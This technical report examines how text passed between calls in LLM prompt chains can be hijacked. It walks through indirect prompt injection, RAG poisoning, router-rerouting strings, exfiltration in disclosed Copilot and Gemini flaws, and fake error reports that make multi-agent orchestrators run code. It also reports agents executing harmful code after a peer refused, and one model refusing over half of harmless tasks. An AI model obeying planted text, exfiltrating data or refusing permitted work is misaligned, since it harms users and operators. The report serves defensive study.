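# Security risks of multi-step prompt chains: query rewriting, intent routing and tool selection

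## What a prompt chain is and why its text decides what runs

A prompt chain is a sequence of calls to a language model in which the output of one call becomes part of the input of the next. Companies build customer-service assistants, research tools and coding assistants this way. One call may turn a user's question into a search query, another may sort the request into a category, and a later one may pick a program to run. This creates a security problem because the text passed between calls influences what the software does next, and some of that text comes from people outside the company. A sentence in a web page or an old support ticket can therefore change what the application does without any change to its code.

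### The parts of a chain

A large language model continues a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) by computing a probability for each possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats. One request and its response make up a model call, and the context window is the maximum amount of text the model can use in that call. If a call depends on information from earlier calls, the application has to put that information back into the context window.

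Retrieval-augmented generation fills part of the context window with outside material. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis and Perez, 2020) used the name for pairing what a model had learned in training with a separate, searchable memory. In the basic design, which has changed little, a retriever finds passages and a generator writes an answer from them. *Characterising and Analysing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Techniques* (Igbekele and Daramola, 2026) lists prompt chaining and routing among the features of newer "agentic" versions, which go beyond a fixed search followed by an answer.

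A tool call is a model's structured request for a program to run a function with given arguments. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling*, the application sends the model a prompt with a list of available tools, and the model may respond with a tool's name and arguments. The application runs the function and returns the result to the model, which then either answers or makes another call. By default, the model determines when to use tools and how many to use.

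An agent is a system that repeats this loop until the task ends. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes agents, in which models direct their own process and tool use, from workflows, in which prewritten code fixes the order of the steps. Many designs, including the example that follows, mix the two.

### A helpdesk assistant

Suppose a customer messages a company's assistant to say the company has billed her twice since she changed her plan. Her message sets off six steps, each a single model call or program operation.

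| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Query rewriting (model) | Her message and the conversation so far | One or more search queries |
| Retrieval (program) | The queries | Matching tickets and web pages |
| Intent routing (model) | Her message and the retrieved text | "Billing" or "account" |
| Tool selection (model) | All of the above, plus the instructions for billing or account handling | A tool call with its arguments |
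| Policy check (model) | The proposed tool call and its context | "Allow" or "block" |
| Execution (program) | The approved tool call | An effect, or text that goes back to tool selection |

The assistant has four tools: read ticket, search documents, update record and send email. Reading a ticket and searching documents are sources, because both bring in text that an outsider may have written. The retrieval step is also a source. Updating a record and sending an email are sinks, because they have effects that matter for security. Both terms come from the analysis of ordinary software, and *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) defines them for agents in much this way.

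This design is ordinary. Anthropic gives the example of routing general questions, refund requests and technical support to different prompts and tools, and it describes customer support agents that pull order histories, issue refunds and update tickets.

### Implicit execution paths

The helpdesk's developers wrote two handlers and four tools, and no ticket can add more, so the code fixes which branches exist. OpenAI's guide shows the usual construction, with a branch for looking up the weather, a branch for sending an email, and an error for any other name. But the model writes the text that names the branch, and it also writes the email's recipient and body.

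The chain's implicit execution path is the order of steps and tool calls that results from model-written text, and it isn't written in any file in the code base. If both handlers can use all four tools and a request leads to three tool calls, there are 2 × 4³ = 128 possible paths, even without counting different arguments, and testers will have seen only a few of them.

He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, give the dependence a compact form. They write an agent's next action as a draw from a probability distribution:

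Aₜ ~ π(· | Hₜ), with Hₜ = (Tᵤ, A₁…Aₜ₋₁, O₁…Oₜ₋₁)

Here π is the model's behaviour, Tᵤ is the user's task, the A terms are the earlier actions, and the O terms are the observations that tools returned. The action Aₜ can include tool calls, each made up of a function and its arguments. The next action depends on the observations as well as the user's task, and the formula includes no special protection for the user's words. A change in a retrieved ticket can therefore change which tool call the model is likely to make next.

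In an ordinary program, by contrast, data can affect which function runs only where a programmer wrote a condition that tests it, and a reviewer can find every such condition by reading the code. A billing system that prints a surname from a database on an invoice, for example, proceeds to its next line whatever the surname is. Cai and colleagues distinguish classical software, which branches in if-else statements that an analyst can trace, from language models, which branch inside their network weights. A sentence planted in a model's input can determine which tool runs without any of its wording appearing in the tool call.

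An outsider's text can change what a prompt chain does in two ways. It can trigger a tool that the user's task did not need, as when a question about an invoice ends in a changed account record. Or it can leave the choice of tools alone and alter an argument, so that an email the assistant was going to send anyway goes to a different address. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes the first as a change to control flow (which calls run, in what order and under what conditions) and the second as a change to data flow (the arguments, and the values on which conditions depend). Attacks on data flow are harder to stop, according to He and colleagues, because removing tools does not help when the attacker needs only the ones that the task already uses.

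Developers can partly choose how much of the path stays implicit. OpenAI's guide explains how to force a particular tool or restrict the model to a subset, and it advises against having the model fill in arguments that the application already knows. For example, if the order number comes from an earlier menu, code should pass it on. The guide recommends this to reduce the model's work, but it also removes an argument that a retrieved document could have influenced.

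### Direct and indirect prompt injection

Prompt injection covers attacks that exploit this dependence on text. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, recalls coining the term in 2022 for the mixing of trusted and untrusted content in one context, by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack on databases. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is a user who types the instruction into the system. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker places the instruction in content such as a web page, email or ticket, which the system later reads while handling someone else's request.

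Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. Earlier work had assumed that the user typed the malicious prompt. They pointed out that when a system retrieves text, an attacker can instead plant a prompt where a search is likely to find it. They tested the idea on Microsoft's Bing Chat, a chain that generated search queries from the conversation, ran the search and wrote an answer with citations. Text hidden from visitors to a web page steered the assistant when a user had the page open beside it. Bing Chat ended the session when a user typed certain forbidden prompts, but accepted such prompts when they came from a page. In a separate test application with mock tools for search, email, an address book and memory, planted text changed which tools the model called. These demonstrations showed that the attack was possible but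 did not establish how often it would work.

Reports of attacks on commercial products followed. Willison's June 2025 list runs from ChatGPT in April 2023 to Microsoft 365 Copilot, GitHub's official tool server and GitLab's Duo chatbot, the last three reported within a few weeks of each other. Vendors fixed almost all of these promptly, usually by closing the route through which stolen data could leave. Closing that route doesn't change how the model responds to the planted text.

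The tendency persists in current assistants. In *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, Howard (2026) describes giving Claude and Codex an algebra quiz as a PDF and asking for worked answers. One version contained a sixth problem that was invisible on the page but present in the text software extracts from the file. Both assistants noticed something odd about the document but solved the extra problem anyway. That problem was harmless and close to the assigned work, so the result is weak evidence about how assistants handle dangerous instructions, but it shows that hidden text can enlarge a task without the user's knowledge.

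### Why the model has no firm boundary between data and instructions

Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, in which a programmer pastes a visitor's text into a database command and the database executes part of that text. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the text separately, so the database engine cannot treat the text as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models have no equivalent protection. A model only predicts the next token in a sequence. System instructions, the customer's question and a retrieved ticket all go into that same sequence. According to OpenAI's guide, even the tool definitions go into the system message as text.

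Developers tag each stretch of text a chat model receives as coming from the system, the user, a tool or the model itself. Training teaches the model to rank these sources, so that it uses tool output as information but never follows instructions in it. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested whether models maintain this ranking internally. The researchers wrapped identical web text in different tags and trained simple classifiers, or probes, on the model's internal activations, so that the probes could learn only the effect of the tags. When they applied the probes to a conversation about gardening, the style of the text outweighed its tags. The probes assigned the passages of model reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning when the tags were correct, 83% when all tags were removed, and 85% when the whole conversation was wrapped in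 user tags.

That case study used one small open model, though Ye and colleagues found similar confusion in others. Across their 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out private data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probes measured the least confusion to 70% where they measured the most. In another of their tests, all but one of the models ignored plainly worded injections at least 98% of the time. Models trained to respect tags therefore resist many attacks, but this resistance is a learned tendency that depends on phrasing, which the attacker controls. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly describes delimiters, role labels and written warnings as useful engineering practices that create no hard security boundary.

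Even a perfect separation of commands from data would not prevent every attack. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) points out that an agent has to read data to make decisions, and that an adversary can shape the data to influence those decisions. A ticket that misdescribes a billing dispute as an account problem contains no command, but the helpdesk's routing step may still misroute it.

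### The confused deputy

A wrong step is dangerous because of the authority behind it. *The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 essay by the systems architect Norm Hardy, gave this situation its name in computer security. It describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write in its own directory, which held its usage statistics and the company's billing file. When one user supplied the name of the billing file, the operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the billing data.

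Hardy traced the loss to the compiler having authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the company. When it opened a file, it had no way to specify which authority it was using.

The helpdesk assistant is in the same position. It is allowed to update any customer's record and send mail in the company's name, but a person who files a ticket is not. If text in a retrieved ticket leads the tool selection step to write an update-record call, the database checks the assistant's permission and makes the change. The call consists of a function name, arguments and an identifier, with no field to record whose text led to it.

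David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. Engineers could fix the classical kind, but David C warns that the risk from a model's confusion "may never be totally mitigated", so designers should plan for the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to the tools. For systems in use now, that advice holds even if the forecast proves wrong. *APPA* (2026), a proposal for controlling how information moves through agents, describes the same arrangement as a principal–agent problem in which the agent exercises delegated authority while combining private context, unvetted tool outputs and outside communication channels. Willison's "lethal trifecta" is nearly the same list (private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out), and the helpdesk has all three.

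### The attacker

From here on, we assume an attacker who can write content that the system reads but has no access to its code or model. Cai and colleagues describe a web-level attacker, who can publish web pages, send emails or add entries to a shared database but cannot reach the system prompt, the model's weights or the machines that run the agent. For the helpdesk, this is anyone who can open a ticket or publish a page that the search step might return. They need neither a stolen password nor a flaw in the company's software.

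*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites hiding text intended to manipulate AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments. These pages are evidence of attempts, but they give little indication of how many agents paid.

He and colleagues describe two kinds of attacker. The realistic one knows neither the system's design nor the user's task and cannot watch the session, so must write text that might work on many systems. The adaptive one knows the task and the defences, and revises the text after observing the responses. He and colleagues consider the adaptive attacker unlikely in practice and include it as a stress test. The difference matters when interpreting any success rate, because a defence that stops prewritten text may fail against someone who can keep revising it.

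He and colleagues also exclude cases in which the user delegates the decision. If a user asks an agent to complete whatever is on a to-do list that strangers can edit, a stranger can add an action without having to trick the agent, because the user has authorised the agent to follow the list.

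## Query rewriting and retrieval

The helpdesk's first step rewrites the customer's message as a search query, because people's messages often make poor queries. Suppose the customer has had one answer about her double charge and then writes, "Did that happen last year as well?" A search for those words would find little of use. The rewriting step combines her message with the conversation so far to produce a query that makes sense on its own, such as "duplicate charges after plan change, previous year". In some systems the model writes several differently phrased queries, and the application runs them all and merges the results, so that the search also finds documents that use other words.

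A retriever then ranks the documents. It usually converts the query into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and compares it with the stored embedding of every passage in the collection. The passages with the most similar embeddings, often five or ten of them, go into the next prompt. The ranking does not account for who wrote a passage or whether it is true.

### How retrieved text gets back into a query

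On the first turn, the rewriter has only the customer's own words, so a planted ticket can't affect the query. That changes on later turns. If m is her latest message, H the conversation so far and D the document collection, each turn runs as follows:

q = rewrite(m, H)
C = the K passages in D most similar to q
y = answer(m, H, C)

The application then adds m and y to H. The retrieved passages C influenced the answer y, so they also influence the next query through H. Suppose an old ticket contains the false claim that merged accounts cause double charges, and the assistant repeats it in its first answer. The next query may then include "merged accounts" and retrieve different documents, although the customer never mentioned a merger.

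The route is shorter if the application keeps the retrieved passages themselves in the history. Some designs also alternate between searching and writing several times per request, so the feedback can happen before the user sees any answer.

### Changed queries, changed rankings and carried instructions

Attacks on query rewriting and retrieval can have three effects, which are easy to confuse because all of them may lead to the same wrong answer. An attack can change the query, so that the system searches for the wrong thing and may return legitimate documents that don't fit the request. It can leave the query intact but change the ranking, so that a planted passage takes one of the few places in the prompt, perhaps from a correct one. It can also put an instruction in a retrieved passage, which causes damage at a later step even when the search has worked as intended.

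*A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the process into six stages: outside sources, indexing, retrieval and reranking, assembly of the prompt, generation, and the final response. It sorts 64 attack papers by where each attack first acts. In 42 papers, the attacker plants content before retrieval; in five, the attacker interferes with retrieval itself; in one, by Greshake and colleagues (2023), the attack works through instructions in retrieved text; and the other 16 concern the extraction of private data. The count of one understates how often attacks use such instructions, because several of the planting attacks also carry commands. Only four of the 56 defence papers start with the stored documents, where most of the attacks begin.

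This scheme has no separate stage for query rewriting. Of the five papers on interference with retrieval, three describe attacks that alter the query or its embedding directly, and two describe attacks that tamper with the retriever. Xu and colleagues describe none of these attacks as using a planted document to take over a model that rewrites queries. The literature they collected up to April 2026 therefore includes little work that isolates the rewriter as the hijacked step. To isolate it, researchers would have to run the same conversation with and without the planted text and compare the rewriter's output before any search. The existing studies mostly measure whether planted passages reach the prompt and whether the final answer changes.

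### Poisoned documents and rewritten queries

Poisoning means adding false or manipulative passages to the collection that a system searches. Many poisoning attacks assume that the attacker knows the question in advance and can write passages to match it. A rewriter changes the question, so the passages might no longer match. Two studies that tested this got very different results.

*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 attacks on a common set of tasks. The researchers chose 100 questions for each category of attack, and their default system passed the top five passages to GPT-4o-mini. They also built a conversational version, which rewrites each query using the full dialogue history. To test it, they simulated conversations by having a model split each target question into natural sub-questions, then scored the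 answer to the last one.

The table gives their results for seven attacks, each meant to produce a particular wrong answer, on questions from the Natural Questions dataset. The retrieval score (F1) runs from 0 to 1 and is high when the planted passages are retrieved and few others are.

| What the attacker planted | Success, single question | Success, conversation with rewriting | Retrieval score, single question | Retrieval score, with rewriting |
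|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions (two attacks) | 94–97% | 16–17% | 0.91–0.93 | 0.47–0.52 |
| False passages (PoisonedRAG, two versions) | 62–64% | 38–44% | 0.96 | 0.58–0.65 |
| Passages tuned to the retriever (AGGD) | 51% | 30% | 0.78 | 0.52 |
| Passages designed to work in small numbers (CorruptRAG, two versions) | 88–89% | 34–48% | 0.86–0.95 | 0.49–0.64 |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to rewriting, which makes the planted passages harder to retrieve. This explanation fits the PoisonedRAG rows well, where success and retrieval both fell by roughly 30% to 40%, but it doesn't fully explain the first row. There, retrieval of the planted instructions fell by a little under half while their success fell by more than four fifths, so the model must also have used the retrieved passages differently. The conversational test changed the final question and added a dialogue history as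 well as a rewriting step, and the benchmark doesn't separate the effects of these changes.

The protection also varied with the model. Across the seven models in the conversational test, planted instructions from the simpler of the two attacks succeeded 2% to 29% of the time. The corresponding version of PoisonedRAG, which uses false passages that contain no command for a model to recognise and ignore, succeeded 26% to 46% of the time.

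Some other figures from the conversational test are misleading. Three attacks meant to make the system refuse to answer have reported success rates of 20% to 73%, but these rates count ordinary refusals. The attacks' retrieval scores were zero, so no planted text had reached the model.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *InceptionRAG*, found that rewriting queries gave almost no protection against their attack, which uses two planted passages that look harmless separately but together lead a model to infer a false answer. They wrote the passages for the original question and then searched with five rewritten variants of it. The searches still returned both passages 100% of the time on two datasets and 99.8% on the third.

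The two tests posed different problems for the attacker. The rewritten queries in *InceptionRAG* kept the meaning of a single question, while the benchmark's final query came from a conversation that had split the question into parts. *InceptionRAG* also passed ten passages to the model by default instead of five, and its poisoned passages were designed to work despite changes in wording. A rewriter that only rephrases a question probably gives little protection against this kind of poisoning. One that adds context or narrows the question may give more, but the added context can come from an earlier poisoned answer.

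*InceptionRAG* measured how query rewriting affected retrieval but not the final answer, so it is unknown how often the attack would have changed the answers to rewritten queries. With the original questions, the full attack produced the false answer in 83% to 90% of cases on Gemini 2.0 Flash, but it relied on the attacker being able to send the system up to 25 queries per target. With one fixed version of the planted text, it succeeded in 22% to 65% of cases.

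The other passages in the collection can matter as much as the wording of the query. In the 2025 benchmark, adding more passages with correct answers cut the success rate of the simpler planted-instruction attack from 94% to 16%, and adding still more cut it to 8%. The correct passages displaced planted ones from the top five. A helpdesk with one article on a rare billing problem is more exposed on that subject than on password resets, which dozens of articles may cover.

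### When the query and the documents both change

*PIDP-Attack* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of an attacker who plants a few passages in the searched documents and also adds text to every user's query on its way to the system, for instance through a compromised plugin or proxy. This attacker is stronger than the one assumed for the helpdesk, who can't alter another customer's message.

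The researchers tested eight models on three question-answering datasets, with five planted passages and five places in the prompt. They counted an attack as successful when the response contained the wrong answer the attacker had chosen.

| Dataset | Query and documents altered | Passages written for each known question (PoisonedRAG) | Generic planted passages only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 96–100% | 80–100% | 0% |
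| HotpotQA | 97–100% | 90–100% | 4–8% |
| MS MARCO | 89–99% | 77–94% | 0% |

The combined attack improves modestly on PoisonedRAG, which had already reached 100% against several models on HotpotQA. The larger difference is that the attacker doesn't need to know each question in advance. PoisonedRAG needs a separate set of passages for each question, while the combined attack used one set for every question in a dataset. These generic passages were unrelated to the user's question and almost never reached the prompt without the altered query (their retrieval score was at most 0.02), but with it they scored between 0.84 and 1.00.

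These figures need some caution. Wang and colleagues used a single target answer per dataset, so the near-perfect rates rest on three targets. They also deliberately left out common safeguards, such as marking retrieved text as untrusted, and they mention that the combined attack did worse than PoisonedRAG on some models outside the main comparison. Because no rewriter was involved, the study shows how much changing the query can affect the results, but not whether a planted document could cause a rewriting step to make such a change.

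### Rewriting as a safeguard

Query rewriting might also protect the chain, because a model whose only job is to produce a search query could drop an instruction that doesn't belong in one. Wang and colleagues expect stripping out-of-place text from queries to weaken their attack, but they did not test this.

The closest test is in the 2025 benchmark, which tried paraphrasing as a defence. Paraphrasing did very little against the seven attacks that aim at a particular wrong answer. Five success rates fell by at most five percentage points or stayed the same, and two rose, one from 51% to 60%. It did better against AgentPoison, which depends on a trigger phrase in the query, reducing that attack's success rate from 99% to 48%. This pattern would be expected if paraphrasing removes a query's exact wording but keeps its meaning, since most planted passages match on meaning.

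More elaborate query handling gave mixed results. RQ-RAG, a system that refines its queries over several rounds of search, reduced the success rate of planted instructions from 94–97% to 58–71% and nearly stopped attacks that plant text to make the system refuse. However, PoisonedRAG's false passages succeeded slightly more often against RQ-RAG than against the basic system. FLARE, which skips retrieval when it appears unnecessary, had the lowest attack success rates, at 4% to 12% across the seven targeted attacks. Each of these systems differs from the basic one in more than its queries, so the results can't be attributed to rewriting alone.

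Even with better paraphrasing, a rewriter can't protect against instructions in retrieved documents, because it cleans only the query. If a ticket matches the cleaned query, the ticket's full text enters the next prompt. In the helpdesk, the routing step also receives the customer's original message, including any instruction that the rewriter dropped from the query.

### Disclosed flaws in Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot

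Security companies have found flaws that let commercial assistants treat search text as instructions. Tenable's *The Trifecta* (2025) describes one in Google's Gemini, which could use a person's search history to personalise its answers. A malicious website could add entries to the history of anyone who visited it. When the victim later used Gemini, the model read those entries and followed the instructions in them. In Tenable's demonstration, Gemini put the user's saved information into a link in its reply. Clicking the link would have sent that information to the attacker.

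Google rolled back the vulnerable model and says it has continued to harden the feature. The case shows that stored text can return as input long after it was written, much as earlier answers do in a conversation. Tenable demonstrated a changed reply, but its account doesn't show that a rewriting step produced a different query.

In June 2026 a similar confusion appeared in Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise, which searches a company's emails, meetings and files. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) explains that a link to a genuine Microsoft address could contain text for the search box. When an employee clicked the link, Copilot treated the text as both a search query and instructions, and looked through the employee's mailbox. It then wrote a reply containing an image address that included what it had found. The browser requested the image before Copilot's output filter had finished. The request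 went through Bing, which the page's security rules allowed, and carried the data to the attacker's server.

Microsoft's advisory *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) classifies the flaw as command injection, a family of software errors that includes SQL injection. Microsoft has fixed it. The attacker's text arrived as the query itself, submitted under the employee's name, so the attack didn't depend on a document ranking highly or a rewriter failing. Varonis stresses that the theft needed all three weaknesses, two of which were ordinary web flaws. In August, TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reported CoSnitch, another attack chain from Varonis, which combined malicious links with text planted in Copilot's lasting memory. Microsoft has patched that as well.

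A third set of Copilot flaws, like the earlier EchoLeak, needed no click. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) describes an email that sits unopened in an employee's inbox until Copilot retrieves it for a legitimate request. A hidden instruction in the email then leads Copilot to send private data out. The search could work as designed, since the email only had to be among the results. Microsoft closed the three routes between September 17 and November 15, 2026, and Cato knows of no real attacks that used them.

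## Intent routing

After retrieval, the helpdesk's routing step chooses between "billing" and "account", which determines the instructions used for tool selection. In many systems, the choice also determines which tools the handler can call and which records it can read. For example, a billing handler might be able to see invoices and issue refunds, while an account handler can change a customer's login email address. Alsheich, Peleg and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Firewall*, call the router a privileged component because its choice determines which agent sees the request, which tools run and what happens next.

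Later steps usually don't check whether the route was correct. If a misleading ticket causes the router to send a billing dispute to the account handler, each later tool call may look normal for an account request.

### How a router chooses

The simplest routers use rules written in code, such as a keyword test or a menu where the customer picks a topic. An embedding router stores example requests for each category and picks the category whose examples are most similar to the new request. A trained classifier, usually a small model, learns from labelled requests to score each category. Developers can also give a general language model a prompt that describes the available handlers and have it choose one.

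Embedding routers and classifiers both compare scores. If x is the text that the router reads and s(c, x) is the score of category c, then

route(x) = the category c with the highest s(c, x)

In the helpdesk, x includes the retrieved text, so an outsider can write part of x. Suppose the customer's message alone would score 0.6 for billing and 0.4 for account. A retrieved ticket about login trouble could make account score higher than billing, even if the ticket contains no instructions. A menu avoids this problem because the code reads only the customer's selection.

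A general language model may also follow instructions in the text it reads. Alsheich and colleagues gave routers a choice of four honest agents and one malicious agent, which could not answer any question but had a description containing instructions aimed at the router. AutoGen, an open-source framework in which a language model reads such descriptions, chose the malicious agent 67% of the time on one set of questions and 75% on another. A router based on embeddings chose it 1% and 6% of the time. The researchers' own router, which ignores descriptions and relies on how well each agent did on test questions, chose it less than 1% of the time.

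This attacker has to register an agent, which a person who files a ticket can't do. Even if a router ignores the descriptions, an attacker can still manipulate the request itself. In a separate test, the researchers reworded harmful requests to steer them towards agents that would comply. The embedding router's error rate rose from 64% to more than 86%, while their own router's rose from 55% to at most 63%.

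### Routers for models, agents and traffic

The word "router" also refers to components that do other jobs, and most published attacks target those rather than intent routers.

| Component | What it chooses | What a changed choice affects |
|---|---|---|
| Intent router | The handler for a request | Instructions, tools and accessible data |
| Model router | A cheap or an expensive model | Cost, quality and resistance to harmful requests |
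| Orchestrator | The next agent or step | The order of actions and whose tools run |
| Third-party API router | The provider that receives the traffic | Where prompts go and which model answers |

Some routers also choose which safety policy applies to a request, so an attack on the router can weaken a later check.

A third-party API router sits between an application and model providers so developers can reach many models through one connection. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* that the router handles all traffic in readable form and can rewrite a response before the application acts on it. A malicious router can therefore replace a harmless response after the model has written it, unlike prompt injection, which changes what the model writes. They cite a survey of 428 routers in which nine inserted malicious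 tool calls and 18 misused credentials that passed through them. In their own tests, four coding agents without extra safeguards stopped none of the inserted calls.

Someone who only files tickets has no access to this traffic. Screening tickets and web pages would not protect against a malicious API router. Fu and colleagues argue that model providers need to offer a way to verify that a response arrived unchanged.

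### Control plane integrity

A control plane is the part of a system that decides which models run and what input each one gets. Shafran, Schuster and colleagues (2025), in *Rerouting LLM Routers*, define control plane integrity as the property that adversarial queries cannot subvert these decisions. To make this precise, they record the sequence of model calls that a system makes and state a policy that the record must satisfy. For a router that chooses between a strong, expensive model and a weak, cheap one, the policy might limit the share of requests that go to the strong model:

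(number of requests sent to the strong model) / (all requests) ≤ ε

An attack succeeds if its inputs make the system break the policy, even if the answers are still correct, because the attacker's target is the choice of model. A similar policy for the helpdesk might require that questions about invoices never reach a handler that can change login details.

The researchers tested four open-source model routers: one based on similarity to past questions, one on matrix factorisation (which learns a score for each pairing of model and question), one on a small BERT classifier, and one on a fine-tuned language model. Each router sent roughly half of the unmodified questions to the strong model. The researchers then added the same short string of tokens to the start of every question in a run. When they knew the router's design and settings, the string diverted 73% to 100% of the questions bound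 for the weak model to the strong one. Strings prepared against a different router worked less reliably but often still succeeded.

Checking only the answers would not have revealed a problem, because their quality generally didn't drop. On grade-school maths problems, accuracy rose from 44–50% to 63–67% because the stronger model was now solving more of them.

Results on commercial routers varied widely. The added strings moved 79% to 91% of the affected questions to the strong model on Unify, but only 15% to 21% on NotDiamond in the main test. On OpenRouter, 31 of the 40 strings changed nothing, but the other 9 sent every question to GPT-4o, which raised the cost more than eightfold.

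Ordinary instructions, such as asking the router to treat a question as difficult, did not work well in these tests. This fits how the routers work, since they score a question instead of following it. A sentence that could hijack a general language model might therefore have no effect on a classifier, while a meaningless string might change the classifier's score without affecting the language model.

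A filter for unnatural text caught 97% of the altered questions for one router and wrongly flagged 3% of the normal ones. At the same threshold, it caught none of the altered questions when the strings used to alter them were chosen to look natural as well.

### Measurements of four routers and a proposed detector

*RerouteGuard* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests the same four types of router against three existing attacks. One requires knowledge of the router's internal workings, one requires only its scores, and one requires no access to the router. The attacker has three possible goals: to raise costs by making the router choose the strong model, to lower quality by making it choose the weak one, or to send a harmful request to whichever model is more likely to comply.

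Each cell of the table gives two success rates, the first for the attack that uses the router's scores and the second for the attack without access to them. Attacks for the first two goals use grade-school maths questions, and those for the third use harmful requests.

| Router | Raise costs | Lower quality | Bypass safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT classifier | 99% / 90% | 74% / 39% | 23% / 14% |
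| Matrix factorisation | 99% / 63% | 95% / 77% | 92% / 63% |
| Similarity to past questions | 90% / 79% | 71% / 18% | 45% / 10% |
| Fine-tuned language model | 86% / 41% | 10% / 30% | 9% / 36% |

The attack that uses internal workings applied directly only to the fine-tuned language model, where it succeeded 69% of the time at raising costs, 9% at lowering quality and 6% at bypassing safety. *RerouteGuard* gives an average success rate above 80% in its conclusion, but that figure covers only attempts to raise costs. Across all nine combinations of router and attack, the averages here are about 80% for raising costs, 47% for lowering quality and 33% for bypassing safety. Adding text tends to make a question look more complex, which helps an attacker who wants the strong model and hinders one who wants the weak model.

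The figures for the attack without access may also be too high, because Zhang and colleagues prepared it by using the four routers under test to select questions. A real attacker without access would have needed substitute routers.

When the attack on the matrix-factorisation router worked, the share of harmful requests that received a harmful answer rose from 43% to 73%, with no change to either of the models behind the router.

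The researchers propose a detector that screens questions before they reach the router. It compares each new question with four normal ones, using a network trained to recognise whether two questions belong to the same class, and takes a majority vote. It detected nearly all the altered questions and took about 9 milliseconds per question. When four routers voted on each decision instead, the attack still succeeded at least 99% of the time.

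The detector was trained and tested on different strings produced by the same three attack methods, so its near-perfect score is weak evidence of how it would handle an unfamiliar method. When attackers knew the detector's internal workings and adjusted to them, 26% to 32% of attacks succeeded.

Both *RerouteGuard* and *Rerouting LLM Routers* put the attacker's text in the query and measured which of two models answered it. An intent router in a prompt chain chooses among handlers, and the attacker's text may reach it inside a retrieved ticket, surrounded by other material. Neither study tested whether its success rates apply to that kind of router. *False Floors* (2026), an evaluation of routing and safety, likewise distinguishes an attacker who influences the router from one whose instruction arrives in a tool result after the model has been chosen, and warns that a result against one does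 not carry over to the other.

Router design may still matter. *Securing Agentic AI* (2026) describes trained neural routers as more susceptible to adversarial text than routers that use similarity alone. The table above only partly supports this view. The similarity router did well against the attack without access when the goal was to lower quality or bypass safety, but attempts to raise its costs succeeded 79% to 90% of the time.

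### Redirecting a system of agents

An orchestrator makes a routing decision repeatedly, and the results of earlier steps help determine the next one. Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, represent such a system as a directed graph:

MAS = (A, C)

Here A is the set of agents and C is the set of connections through which one agent's output can reach another. A run of the system produces an action trace, which lists the agents' actions in order and the outputs that led from each to the next. If an agent opens a planted document d′, the trace becomes

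A₁ → A₂ → … → Aₙ(d′) → attack trace

The system can do exactly what the user asked until it opens the document. The attack then replaces the rest of the trace with actions the attacker chose. Triedman and colleagues call this control-flow hijacking.

The attack passes off data, such as the contents of a file, as metadata, such as a report that a step has failed. An orchestrator needs metadata to recover from ordinary errors. In the experiments, a reading agent opened content that imitated an error report and passed it on as its own result. The orchestrator then sent the task to an agent that could run code. The reading agent acted as a confused deputy because it made an outsider's request appear to come from a trusted part of the system.

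Triedman and colleagues tested three open-source frameworks with models from 2024, mainly GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5. They intercepted the attacker's code and counted an attack as successful if the system would otherwise have run it. The table compares a malicious web page with earlier forms of indirect prompt injection and with a direct request from the user to run harmful code.

| System | Malicious web page | Earlier indirect injection | Direct request |
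|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, orchestrator with a task ledger | 58% | 0% | 26% |
| AutoGen, orchestrator without a ledger | 64% | Not tested | 1% |
| AutoGen, agents in a fixed order | 58% | 1% | 6% |
| CrewAI, default orchestrator | 53% | 0% | 0% |
| MetaGPT, data analysis agent | 45% | 0% | 50% |

These are the published averages across models. Averaging the per-model figures listed beside them gives somewhat higher values, 49% to 77%, but the same pattern.

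GPT-4o never ran the harmful code when a user asked for it directly, yet the web page attack succeeded against systems built on GPT-4o in 58% to 90% of runs. In some runs, one agent refused or identified the danger, but another completed the action anyway. A model's refusal rate in a chat is therefore a poor guide to what a group of agents will do.

In the system with a fixed order, developers had decided in advance when each agent would take its turn, but the attack worked about as often as it did with an orchestrator. The fixed order didn't limit what each agent did on its turn, because the agent still read the earlier messages and used them to decide what to do.

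Newer models resist a standard set of attacks much better than older ones. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) divided the tools of an existing security benchmark among several agents and ran 949 attacked tasks per model. Without added defences, attacks succeeded 36% of the time with GPT-4.1 and 25% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but 1.5% with Claude Fable 5 and never with GPT-5.5. Claude Fable 5 also refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks, so its low rate may partly reflect caution about the benchmark itself. The attacks did not adapt to the models, and the researchers caution that GPT-5.5's result does not show general immunity.

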